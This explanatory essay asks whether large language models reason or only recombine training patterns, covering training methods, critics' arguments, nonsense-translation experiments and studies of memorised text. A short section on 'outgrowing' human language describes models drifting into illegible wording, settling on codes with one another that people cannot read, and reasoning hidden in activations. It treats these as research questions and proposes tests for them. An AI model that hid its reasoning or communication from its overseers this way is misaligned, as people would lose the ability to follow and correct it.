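# Do large language models think or only recombine patterns, and could they outgrow human language?

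## What does a language model do with words, and what is in dispute?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which engineers tune on examples instead of writing rules by hand. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine such a model with software that runs the conversation. These systems write essays and computer code, translate, and solve mathematical problems, and people have argued for years about whether they think or only recombine patterns.

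Some critics make the recombination claim, which is that a model's output only rearranges patterns in its training data. Others hold that models form concepts, reason with them and put the result into words. If models do reason, human language may stop suiting their reasoning, and people may lose the ability to follow it. This section starts with the mechanics, which hardly anyone disputes.

### From text to the next token

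*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses the fragment "Data visualization empowers" to show how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, works. GPT-2 first cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes. This fragment has four: "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers".

The odd cut in the last word comes from the way engineers build the list of tokens. They start with single characters and keep adding the strings that occur most often in the training data until the list reaches a set size. GPT-2's list has 50,257 tokens, according to *transformers explained again*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The single characters stay on the list, so a model can write any string, including strings absent from its training data. If a model is confined to familiar language, the cause is its probabilities rather than its vocabulary.

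The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token and adds numbers that encode the token's position. From here until the last step, it works on numbers alone. Researchers use the term "activations" for the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The larger version of the model keeps 5,120 numbers for each token, and 64 successive layers of computation rewrite them.

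Within a layer, attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a list of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, then mixes in their values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", in which attention can carry information about "class" into the activations for "it". A small network then updates each token's activations separately, and the next layer repeats the process. Cho and colleagues explain that earlier layers tend to capture simple features of the text and later layers more abstract ones.

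From the final activations of the last token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far:

P(next token | all earlier tokens)

That is the model's entire output. In *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical account of these systems, the probability of a complete sequence is the product of these probabilities, one for each token.

A separate routine picks one token from the list. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In one display from Cho and colleagues, with the temperature at 0.5, GPT-2 gives "visualize" 73.27%, "create" 15.69% and "see" 6.55%. At a higher temperature, the same candidates are nearly level, with "visualize" at 22.26% and "create" at 20.61%. The program then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure.

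In a standard model, every token goes through the same fixed number of layers, and only the token itself passes from the top layer back to the bottom. A calculation too long for one pass through the layers therefore has to continue in written text. The intermediate text a model writes before giving its answer is called a chain of thought. It can be very long. While Ettinger and colleagues were training the reasoning version of Olmo 3, its responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The term "chain of thought" leaves open whether the text accurately describes the underlying computation.

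### What training rewards

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. A new network predicts at random. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.69 if the probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty. Ettinger and colleagues repeated this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text.

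Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) argues that someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" into a bare model, with no chatbot built around it, is really asking how that text tends to continue in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer for the same reason that "the Shire" is a good answer to where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, since both are likely continuations of the text.

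Supervised fine-tuning is further training that uses the same arithmetic, but on a curated set of questions with good answers for the model to imitate. Olmo 3 was trained on about 2.3 million of these examples, and other models had written most of the reasoning in them. A model can therefore learn from text that no human wrote, and it can pick up habits that another model acquired in its own training.

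Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for training that rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check, whatever the reasoning text looks like. In the set-up that *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) describes, supervised fine-tuning needs a question, a written rationale and an answer, while RLVR needs only the question and the answer, so the model has to produce its own rationale.

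The checking program of Ettinger and colleagues gives a mathematics answer 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it does not. It checks code by running tests. The model makes several attempts at the same question, and the training procedure subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. If three attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.375, so each right attempt counts +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight score the same, every difference from the average is zero, so the model has nothing to learn from the group and the developers discard it.

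Only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train the model to imitate existing text. The RLVR score does not depend on how a person would have worded the argument. The usual RLVR formula subtracts a penalty when the model's probabilities move far from those of an earlier version, which discourages changes in how it writes, but Ettinger and colleagues left that term out. Developers can also add rules about format or language. Without any such restraint, training can change the model's wording in whatever way produces more right answers.

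RLVR does not necessarily free a model from its data, because the attempts it rewards come from a network already shaped by imitation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) recounts that even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that skipped supervised fine-tuning and earned rewards only from rules about correct answers and format, began as a pretrained model. A critic can fairly argue that the rewards just select among patterns that were there from the start. Still, it is no longer accurate to describe a language model as only a machine for imitating human text. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls RLVR the major new stage of 2025 and writes that models trained this way develop strategies that "look like 'reasoning' to humans". The inner quotation marks are Karpathy's, and the dispute is about whether these strategies are in fact reasoning.

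### Four readings of the recombination claim

Models learn to predict tokens, but it does not follow that predicting tokens is all they do. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy. It leaves out the later stages of training, and the goal that shaped a system is not a full description of what the system does. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that a model could also be called a mere number cruncher, and it is unclear why "next-token predictor" should be the right level of description. A low-level description and a higher-level one can both be true, but these replies do not show that the higher-level one is.

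It also matters what "recombine" means, because critics use it for at least four different claims.

The most literal version of the claim that models only recombine patterns is that they copy passages from their training data. The philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case in 1981, a machine now known as "Blockhead" that converses by looking up each remark in a giant database of all possible exchanges. Long word-for-word matches between a model's good answers and its training data would support the copying claim, and so would a sharp drop in accuracy on questions with no close match there. Answers that are both correct and absent from the data count against it. Novelty alone is weak evidence, since gibberish can be new too. Checking for matches also requires the training data, which few developers publish.

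Every book in English rearranges known letters, so the claim that language models only rearrange known parts means little unless it specifies what the parts are and which arrangements count as familiar. Millière and Buckner give a sceptical version worth testing, that models succeed on cases close to their training examples (interpolation) and fail where the examples give little or no support (extrapolation). Researchers can test this by leaving certain patterns out of the training data. They might train a model on sentences in which a certain word is always the subject and then test it with that word as the object, or test it on phrases nested more deeply than any in its training sentences.

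Failure on the held-back structures supports the rearranging view, as does a sharp drop in accuracy when only the phrasing of a question changes. Success is evidence against it, and stronger evidence if researchers can find the activations that carry the rule and change the output by altering those activations. A single failure is weak evidence, since people who know a rule also make mistakes for unrelated reasons.

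**Form without meaning.** On this view, a model could pass all of those tests and still be manipulating symbols that mean nothing to it. It would be like a person trying to learn a language from a dictionary written only in that language, where every word is explained by other words and never connected to a thing. Which observations matter depends on the theory of meaning. If meaning requires contact with the world or an intention to communicate, then knowing that a model was trained only on text largely settles the question against it, before any experiment. If a concept's meaning lies in its role in inference, experiments can provide substantial evidence.

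Millière and Buckner set out two conditions for treating activations as a representation of a feature. Researchers must be able to read the feature off the activations, and altering it there must change the output to match. It would count against the form-only reading if features of the situation a text describes, such as where an object is, met both conditions, and in its favour if only features of the wording did. Philosophers who demand direct contact with the world will be unmoved by either result, which is consistent with their view. Other philosophers usually want an account of what would make a representation wrong, in addition to these two tests.

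The most ambitious reading of the claim that models only recombine patterns is that they can be original, and perhaps even understand, but cannot go beyond the concepts in their data. A new theorem would not refute this if its proof used only concepts already in the textbooks. A model would have to draw a useful distinction that nobody can find in the training data, useful for example because it makes a proof or a prediction possible. Repeated failure on tasks that need such a distinction would support the claim.

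This reading is the hardest to test. We can easily search trillions of tokens for a phrase, but not for an idea. A critic can also describe any new concept as a combination of old ones, though the same is true of human concepts. A fair test has to define in advance what would count as new.

### Four ways to outgrow human language

"Outgrowing" human language can also mean several things. The mildest is language drift, in which a model keeps human words but its wording or word meanings move away from ordinary usage. Drift reduces legibility, which is how well a reader, human or machine, can follow a text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a small example, listing language mixing among the model's limitations. A better sign of serious drift would be text that fluent readers confidently misread, or a chain of thought that stops leading to the right answer once someone replaces its odd phrases with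 what they seem to mean.

Models that work together might also settle on a code. Unlike drift, which can happen to one model by itself, a code needs a sender and a receiver. It would be evidence of a code if the receiver acted correctly on messages people cannot interpret, but made mistakes when someone rewrote those messages in plain words.

Latent reasoning, also called "neuralese", is reasoning carried from step to step in a model's activations instead of in written tokens. Every model computes something between one token and the next, so the open question is how long a chain of steps can run there. Researchers would have good evidence of such a chain if they could read, from the activations, intermediate results that never appear in the text, and if altering those results changed the answer. The concepts involved could still be ordinary ones that the model doesn't write down.

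Finally, a model might have concepts that no human language has words for. This would be true in a weak sense if some activations consistently affected the model's output but matched no existing term. The sense is weak because people often coin new words. In a stronger sense, no explanation of any length would let a person use the concept. The evidence for this would be that people still cannot predict how the model applies the concept after hearing the best explanation anyone can give.

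A system that doesn't grasp meaning could still drift away from human language or settle on a code with another system, so the form-only reading is compatible with a good deal of outgrowing. The ceiling reading is less flexible. If a model is found to have a concept that no human word expresses, anyone who holds this reading has to say that the concept was already in the data, in a pattern no human writer had noticed.

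## Why do critics say that models only recombine existing patterns?

The best-known arguments that models only recombine existing patterns come from linguists, a science-fiction writer and a group of social scientists. Some argue that no system can learn what words mean from text alone. Others accept that a model learns a great deal from its training text but doubt that it can go far beyond it. None of these arguments depends on models copying text word for word.

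### Can text alone teach meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, build their argument on a definition (NLU stands for natural language understanding). Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, and I is the set of communicative intents, meaning what speakers want to get across. M is the set of pairs (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i, and understanding an expression means recovering i from e. A model trained only on text receives the expressions without the intents. More text doesn't supply the intents, so by this definition no amount of text is enough for the model to learn to understand language.

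Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A describes a new invention, a coconut catapult. The octopus has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it repeats something B often said, "Cool idea, great job!" Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and the octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the bear question, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

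The story claims that the octopus never understands and that it will eventually be found out. The first claim follows from the definition of understanding, which is also its weakness. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that systems that handle only form fail by definition. Bender and Koller accept this when they discuss translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no paired sentences. They write that if such programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, it might follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

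The prediction that the octopus will give itself away rests on a weaker argument, which is that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. That holds only if it cannot learn general rules for producing suitable replies to new messages, and much of the dispute is about whether models can do that. The octopus example therefore supports the form-only reading much more than it supports the view that models fail in unfamiliar situations.

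*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model as a stochastic (that is, probabilistic) parrot, "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. The paper argues that readers supply the meaning they find in the output. To follow any text, we build up a picture of the writer's beliefs and intentions, and we do this even when there is no writer. Although the paper is famous for the parrot description, most of it concerns the costs and harms of large models. In one case it cites, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

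That description combines the form-only reading with the claim that models work by rearranging sequences they have seen. As evidence for this claim, the paper cites experiments on BERT, an early Google language model. BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when researchers added negated versions of the questions so that telltale words no longer gave away the answers. This is good evidence about BERT on that test, but Van Dijk (2025), in *Theory of mind in language, minds, and machines*, objects to the wider conclusion. As models learn to predict words, they also learn to represent which words group into phrases and how meanings relate, though nobody trained them to do either. "Stitching" is a poor description of this, whether or not the models understand anything.

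Bender has not softened this criticism. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (January 2026) argued that the term "AI" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and grouped language models with programs that generate synthetic images and video. In *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the parrots paper, Salvaggio (2026) calls the parrot analogy "increasingly contested" and notes that Bender and a co-author, Mitchell, each wrote an update this year.

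### Relations, reference and rewards

One reply is that much of meaning lies in relations between words. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers*, a short 2025 post, summarises Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill's case for this. The word "justice" has a meaning even though nobody can point at justice. Even "postage stamp", which names a physical thing, gets most of its meaning from its relations to payment, letters and delivery. Models that have processed only text also reproduce many of the similarities between colours.

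*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) extends the point to vision. A model's embeddings are lists of numbers that place similar items near one another. Embeddings from a text-only model and a vision model can line up closely after a simple linear transformation, which roughly means rotating and stretching one set to fit the other. Text therefore seems to carry a good deal of the structure of the visible world, which counts against the view that it contains no such information. But this alignment doesn't give a model the communicative intents in Bender and Koller's definition, and somebody outside the text-only model still has to find the transformation.

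*The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) traces the impasse to the word "understanding". If it means knowledge of structure, text is obviously enough, but if it means the ability to act in the world, text obviously isn't. Much of the disagreement over the octopus thought experiment comes from confusing the two meanings.

Another reply concerns reference, the link between a word and what it stands for. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects, but people often fail this kind of test too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms because he got it from a community in which some people can tell them apart. Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. We can talk about Aristotle because his name reached us through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024), whose argument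 the same post describes, suggest that a model's words might refer in this way, through their history of use.

On Kripke's account, each speaker in the chain has to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. A recording of someone saying "Aristotle" has no such intention, and a sceptic will say that a language model is more like the recording than the speaker. (Whether models have intentions or beliefs at all is a separate dispute.) The reply also proves less than it may seem to, because referring to something requires little knowledge of it. Putnam could refer to elms while knowing very little about them. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, an octopus could refer to coconuts and still be unable to help someone facing a bear.

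Reinforcement learning is a stronger objection to the argument, because Bender and Koller partly conceded the point in 2020. Their argument concerns systems trained only to predict strings. In one version, a model reads all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and must then work out the result of running a program. They call this test ridiculous because the model has never seen what programs do. Colleagues had pointed out that shared code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner able to interpret these tests would have "partial grounding".

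RLVR on code, which rewards a model for passing tests, now provides something very similar. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and the reward depends on that function. Reinforcement learning has also become a substantial part of training. According to the 2025 post, it took half the computing power used to train Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

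So the octopus argument, as stated, does not cover models trained this way. A critic can still reply that passing Java tests doesn't connect the word "coconut" to coconuts. In mathematics, too, the checker often only compares one string with another. On this view, a model could partly understand what code means while most of its English remained as ungrounded as the octopus's.

### What does a compressed copy keep?

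*ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023) opens with a photocopier error. In 2013, a German construction company found that its Xerox machine had labelled all three rooms on a copied floor plan 14.13 square metres, although the original gave 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42. To save space, the machine stored similar-looking patches of the page only once. This is lossy compression, which discards detail and fills it in later, as the JPEG format does for photographs.

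Chiang thinks ChatGPT is much like a program that has to store the whole web in a hundredth of the space it needs. Such a program would have to throw away the exact wording and keep statistical regularities, from which it could reconstruct the gist. He compares ChatGPT's fabrications to the wrong room sizes, since both are plausible enough that you only catch them by checking the original. He thinks its paraphrasing also misleads us. A student who puts a textbook into new words has usually learned something, so we assume the same of ChatGPT, which rephrases because it no longer has the original words.

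This is almost the reverse of the copying claim and supports the interpolation reading instead. Chiang also considers the objection that good enough compression might require understanding, since the best way to compress a million worked sums is to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. He answers that GPT-3 hadn't done this. It got sums with two-digit numbers right almost every time but sums with five-digit numbers right only about 10% of the time, and its mistakes suggested that it wasn't carrying the 1. That was a fair observation about a model from 2020, but it can't be a general argument against language models, because by the same reasoning a model that did learn to carry would have grasped the principle.

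Chiang also proposed dropping the comparison once models write text good enough to train new models on. He expected OpenAI to do its best to keep model-written text out of GPT-4's training data. But Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning included model-written reasoning, so by Chiang's test the comparison no longer holds for at least part of training. A defender of the comparison can reply that people and checking programs select which outputs to keep, which adds information the generating model didn't have.

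Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, borrow the JPEG comparison and place it in a longer history that includes market prices. A price condenses many facts about production into one number that buyers can act on without knowing those facts, and nobody mistakes it for a mind. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is drawing, through a machine, on thousands of earlier job applicants. They argue that intelligent agents perceive a changing world, revise their picture of it and set themselves new goals, whereas large models do none of this and "have no conception of truth and falsity", and that making the models bigger won't help.

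The price example shows that useful compression can happen without thought, but brains compress too, so it doesn't show that language models compress without thought. RLVR also complicates the contrast with agents, because the model makes attempts and changes according to which ones pass. It is revising something in response to results, even if only during training and towards goals that its developers chose.

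The more testable part of this view is its prediction of where models will fail. Because training rewards accuracy on average, Farrell and colleagues expect models to do best in common situations and worst in rare or entirely new ones. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) repeat this in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, and add that a model may give no sign when a situation is beyond its abilities. They now describe language models as "coarse-grainings" of their training text, simplified representations that keep some features and drop the rest.

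All this favours the view that models interpolate between existing patterns. It gives less support to the claim that they cannot go beyond the concepts in their data, because Farrell and Shalizi allow that some of a model's coarse-grainings, or ways of grouping details into broader categories, may correspond to no human concept. A model could therefore summarise human writing using categories that no writer had thought of.

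### Prediction without explanation

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) make the broader argument that programs like ChatGPT can describe and predict but not explain. "The apple falls" is a description, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation adds that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity, which requires a sense of what could and could not be the case. They argue that children have this sense for language because an innate grammar limits the languages a child can learn, and that this limit is why a child can learn from a little speech. They say that programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages equally well, and can learn that the earth is flat as easily as that it is round. In their view, such programs can only offer probabilities, whereas a good theory is often improbable.

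Critics can consistently fault models both for learning too much and for being limited by their data. A learner that rules nothing out in advance needs data to settle every question, so it has little to go on where the data stop. The argument therefore supports the interpolation reading, and the remarks about improbable theories also support the ceiling reading.

Chomsky and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their argument. The sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to" means that other people can't reason with John. They write that a program "may well" take it to mean that John won't talk to other people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. They don't report trying the sentence on ChatGPT, and they cite no experiment for the claim about impossible languages, though researchers could invent such languages and measure how fast models learn them. In the conversation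 they print, about the ethics of making Mars habitable, ChatGPT declines to take a side. But they also say that its programmers had restricted it on controversial subjects, so the refusal is poor evidence of what the model could do. In *The False Promise of Chomskyism*, Aaronson was surprised that even many experts critical of language models would not defend the essay.

### Reading nonsense

In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) accept that models match patterns but object to saying that they "merely" do so. Lupyan is a psychologist, and Agüera y Arcas works at Google, which makes some of the models they tested. Their method comes from Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They replace most of the nouns, verbs and other content words in a passage with random pronounceable strings, but keep the word order, the small grammatical words and endings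 such as "-ed". Then they ask a model to translate the result into normal English.

"He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything by itself. When it appeared in a longer passage of similar nonsense, made from an unpublished text, models translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence was "He dragged a second chair".

In a passage about American law, "If a strith phlaint lyss with sprarb phlaint" became "If a state law conflicts with federal law". That passage came from the supplement to a published paper, so it may have been in the training data. The other passages in the table below were too recent to have been included.

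| Passage | Model | What it recovered | What it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text with "BLANK" for every content word | Gemini 3 Pro | Federal law overrides state law, and courts block a Massachusetts law on labels | Cigarette packets instead of hearing aids |
| Football news from the same day | Gemini 2.5 Pro | A player's catches and yards, and a one-year, $12 million deal | Both teams, and "relative mediocrity" became "steady growth" |
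| Reddit post a few days old | OpenAI's o3 | A shopper can't find out whether a grocery product is safe to eat | The flavouring MSG instead of Dutch bacon |
| The same post with "Netherlands" put back | OpenAI's o3 | Nearly everything, including the sandwich meats and the confusing label | Smoked beef instead of bacon |

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas don't report how often this works. They translated about 150 passages of 250 words each, from fiction, podcasts and scripts, and measured how similar the embeddings of each translation were to those of the original. They call this a rough measure and say that full results are forthcoming. Its roughness matters here because two texts on the same subject can have similar embeddings while making opposite claims. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also chose the detailed examples themselves.

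They tested models on a harder case, *The Gostak*, a text adventure game written in an invented vocabulary. Without web access, models could not define its words. After ten minutes of play, one worked out that "dape" was a valid command and that "tunk" probably meant to strike. Unlike the octopus listening in on the cable, the model could try a word and see what happened.

Their explanation draws on construction grammar, which holds that knowing a language means knowing a great many patterns, from single words up to abstract templates such as "someone gave someone something". Each pattern in a nonsense passage narrows the possible meanings only a little, but together they can leave very few. The football story kept its numbers, so "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" suggests catches and yards to anyone who has read enough about American football, even though nobody could look the phrase up in a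 database. Chiang compared models to a blurry web, but Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that models "have learned patterns that allow them to deblur it".

They also argue that people think by matching patterns. Adults who can define an even number sometimes mistake 798 for an odd number, and people who know that a triangle has three sides leave out lopsided ones when asked to pick out triangles. If much of human reasoning is pattern matching, calling a model a pattern matcher doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. But models may still lack some kinds of pattern matching that people have.

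The results are hard to reconcile with copying, at least for the passages that were too new to be in the training data. They also count against the claim that models rearrange familiar strings of words, since most of the words in these passages were new. A critic can still argue that the models recombine more abstract patterns. Every passage was ordinary English in disguise, on an ordinary kind of subject, and the models filled in something plausible where there were too few clues, which is interpolation, though a very impressive sort. Bender and Koller had already allowed in 2020 that accurate translation might not need understanding.

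The football story is better evidence for the critic. The original warns that one great season shouldn't make us forget seven years of mediocrity. Gemini's version says a great season shouldn't make us forget the "steady growth" before it, which no longer works as a warning. One slip by a 2025 model proves little, but it suggests a better experiment. Researchers could restore just enough real words to make an unusual reading the only consistent one, as "Netherlands" nearly did for the bacon, and see whether models adopt that reading or revert to what such texts usually say.

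## How much do models copy, and when do they apply a rule to new cases?

When developers publish their training data, researchers can test the copying claim by searching the data for the model's output. These searches show that models copy more than people do, and some models can recite whole books, but most of what they write has no long match in the data. Showing where the rest comes from takes a different kind of evidence, and the clearest comes from a network so small that researchers could work out how it adds.

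### Searching for copied text

Most searches count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive tokens or words. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, measure the share of a text's n-grams that never appear in the training data. In their example, which uses letters, the training data consists of "hello" and "world" and a model writes "lloyd". Only one of the five letters is new, but two of the four pairs are new (oy and yd), as are two of the three triplets and both runs of four. Longer runs are more often new in any text, so a novelty figure means little without its value of n.

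Their search program, Rusty-DAWG, first turns the training data into a graph whose paths spell out every string in the data. It then goes through the model's text one token at a time, following the matching path and recording the longest string ending at each token that also appears in the training data. Search time does not grow with the size of the training data, which matters here because the data contains 334 billion tokens.

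Pythia, a family of open models, was trained on that much data. Merrill and colleagues compared the models' text with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the data's cutoff date. In the largest model's text, 93% of ten-token runs were new, against 98% in the human text. For two-token runs, the model had the higher share of new ones, at 8% against 5%. So the model repeated long passages somewhat more than people did. Many of these were passages people also copy, such as the opening of a standard software licence, which occurs about 45,000 times in the training data.

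The amount of copying also depends on how the program picks tokens. Merrill and colleagues kept the model's weights the same but lowered the temperature to 0.5, which favours the most likely tokens. The share of new ten-token runs fell from 93% to 71%.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots ordinary requests, such as writing a travel post about Rwanda, and measured how much of the output matched existing text in strings of at least 50 characters. Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text instead. Matching strings made up 7% to 15% of the output, depending on the model. The median for people writing on similar tasks was zero, although some human film reviews were blatant plagiarism.

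Explanatory writing contained at least three times as much matching text as creative writing. Some of this is stock phrasing, but memorization also contributes. When Aerni and colleagues asked models for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events before a model's training cutoff as for later ones. About 2.5% of the texts contained a matching string of 100 characters, but only about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

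In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) combine matches of different lengths between a text and existing web pages into a single score, the Creativity Index. For each length L, they find the share of the text's words that belong to no matching run of L or more words, then add up these shares over all lengths. A text that someone could assemble from long pieces of those pages scores low. Professional writers and historical figures scored 66.2% higher on average than the models, which included GPT-3 and the original ChatGPT.

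Part of this gap comes from training pretrained models to give answers that people prefer, which developers do to turn them into chatbots. This training lowered the models' scores by 30.1% on average. The drop was larger for exact matches than for paraphrases, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the models had converged on a style that people like. In fiction, people's lead over the models roughly doubled, from 52.2% to 102.5%, when the search also counted close paraphrases, because some of the models' apparently new wording was existing text with a few changes.

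### What new wording proves

A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, different five-word strings. A collection of 4.6 trillion tokens contains at most 4.6 trillion five-token runs. Even if every run were a different five-word string, the collection would cover only about one possible string in 68 billion. Five words drawn at random from the vocabulary would therefore almost never match a string from the web.

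Most of these strings are gibberish, and grammar narrows the choice a great deal. But ordinary people also routinely produce new strings without being especially original, as the 98% figure for Reddit posts and papers shows. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked expert writers to judge expressions in human and machine text. Among the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91% were not judged creative. In text from open models, more unusual wording tended to make less sense in context. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) adds that a text can contain original ideas without many unusual phrases.

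A match can mislead too. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the full training data of an open model, 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds. It works in five steps:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. Keep the longest and rarest of them.
3. Fetch up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge the overlapping results.
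5. Rank the documents by relevance to the conversation.

In one example, the model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool traced "I'm going on an adventure" to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the model solved a competition problem, and its calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten appeared word for word in the training data. The fan fiction is a plausible source for the phrase. The calculation is harder to interpret, because the model would write the same text whether it computed the answer or reproduced it from memory. Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the output.

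Exact searches also miss copies with small changes. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), researchers renamed the variables in copied code. Each new name interrupted the match, so OLMoTrace did much worse than a rival method at finding the source of longer excerpts. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise found substantially more memorisation when near-copies were counted. Exact-match percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much a model relies on its sources, since they include coincidental matches and miss altered copies.

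### Memorised books

A more direct test is to give a model part of a passage and see whether it continues word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) did this with 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took a window of 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and calculated the probability that the model would produce exactly the next 50. Then they moved the window forward ten characters and repeated this to the end of the book.

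Since the probabilities of the tokens multiply, the probability of a whole continuation shrinks quickly as it gets longer. A model that gives each correct token a 90% chance will get all 50 right about 0.5% of the time, since 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the probability of the whole continuation was at least 0.1%, or one attempt in a thousand.

To check that good guessing could not produce such results, the researchers tested models on books published after their training. For one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of even 10⁻¹³ per cent. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. In one book from the sample, it could continue only widely copied quotations, including passages from the King James Bible.

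The table below shows how much of each of two books was in passages that a model could continue with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel whose author sued Meta, which makes the Llama models.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.12% |
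| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.26% |

All three models had trained on both books. Given only the first few words of the first chapter, Llama 3.1 70B produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole *Harry Potter* book. Yet across the full collection of nearly 200,000 books, it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages. That average includes a few books that the model stored almost completely. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that commercial models can also reproduce long stretches of some books, though most of their experiments yielded 10% of a book or less.

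### How much can a model store?

If models had enough room to store all their training data, they might rely on memory alone. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this capacity by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, drawn from a list of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each string 64 × 11 = 704 bits. No rule can help a model predict random tokens, so any better-than-chance prediction must come from memory.

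As the number of strings grew, each model stored more information until it reached a limit. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. The figure depends on the set-up. A similar test in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per weight, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work on stored facts that put it at about 2.

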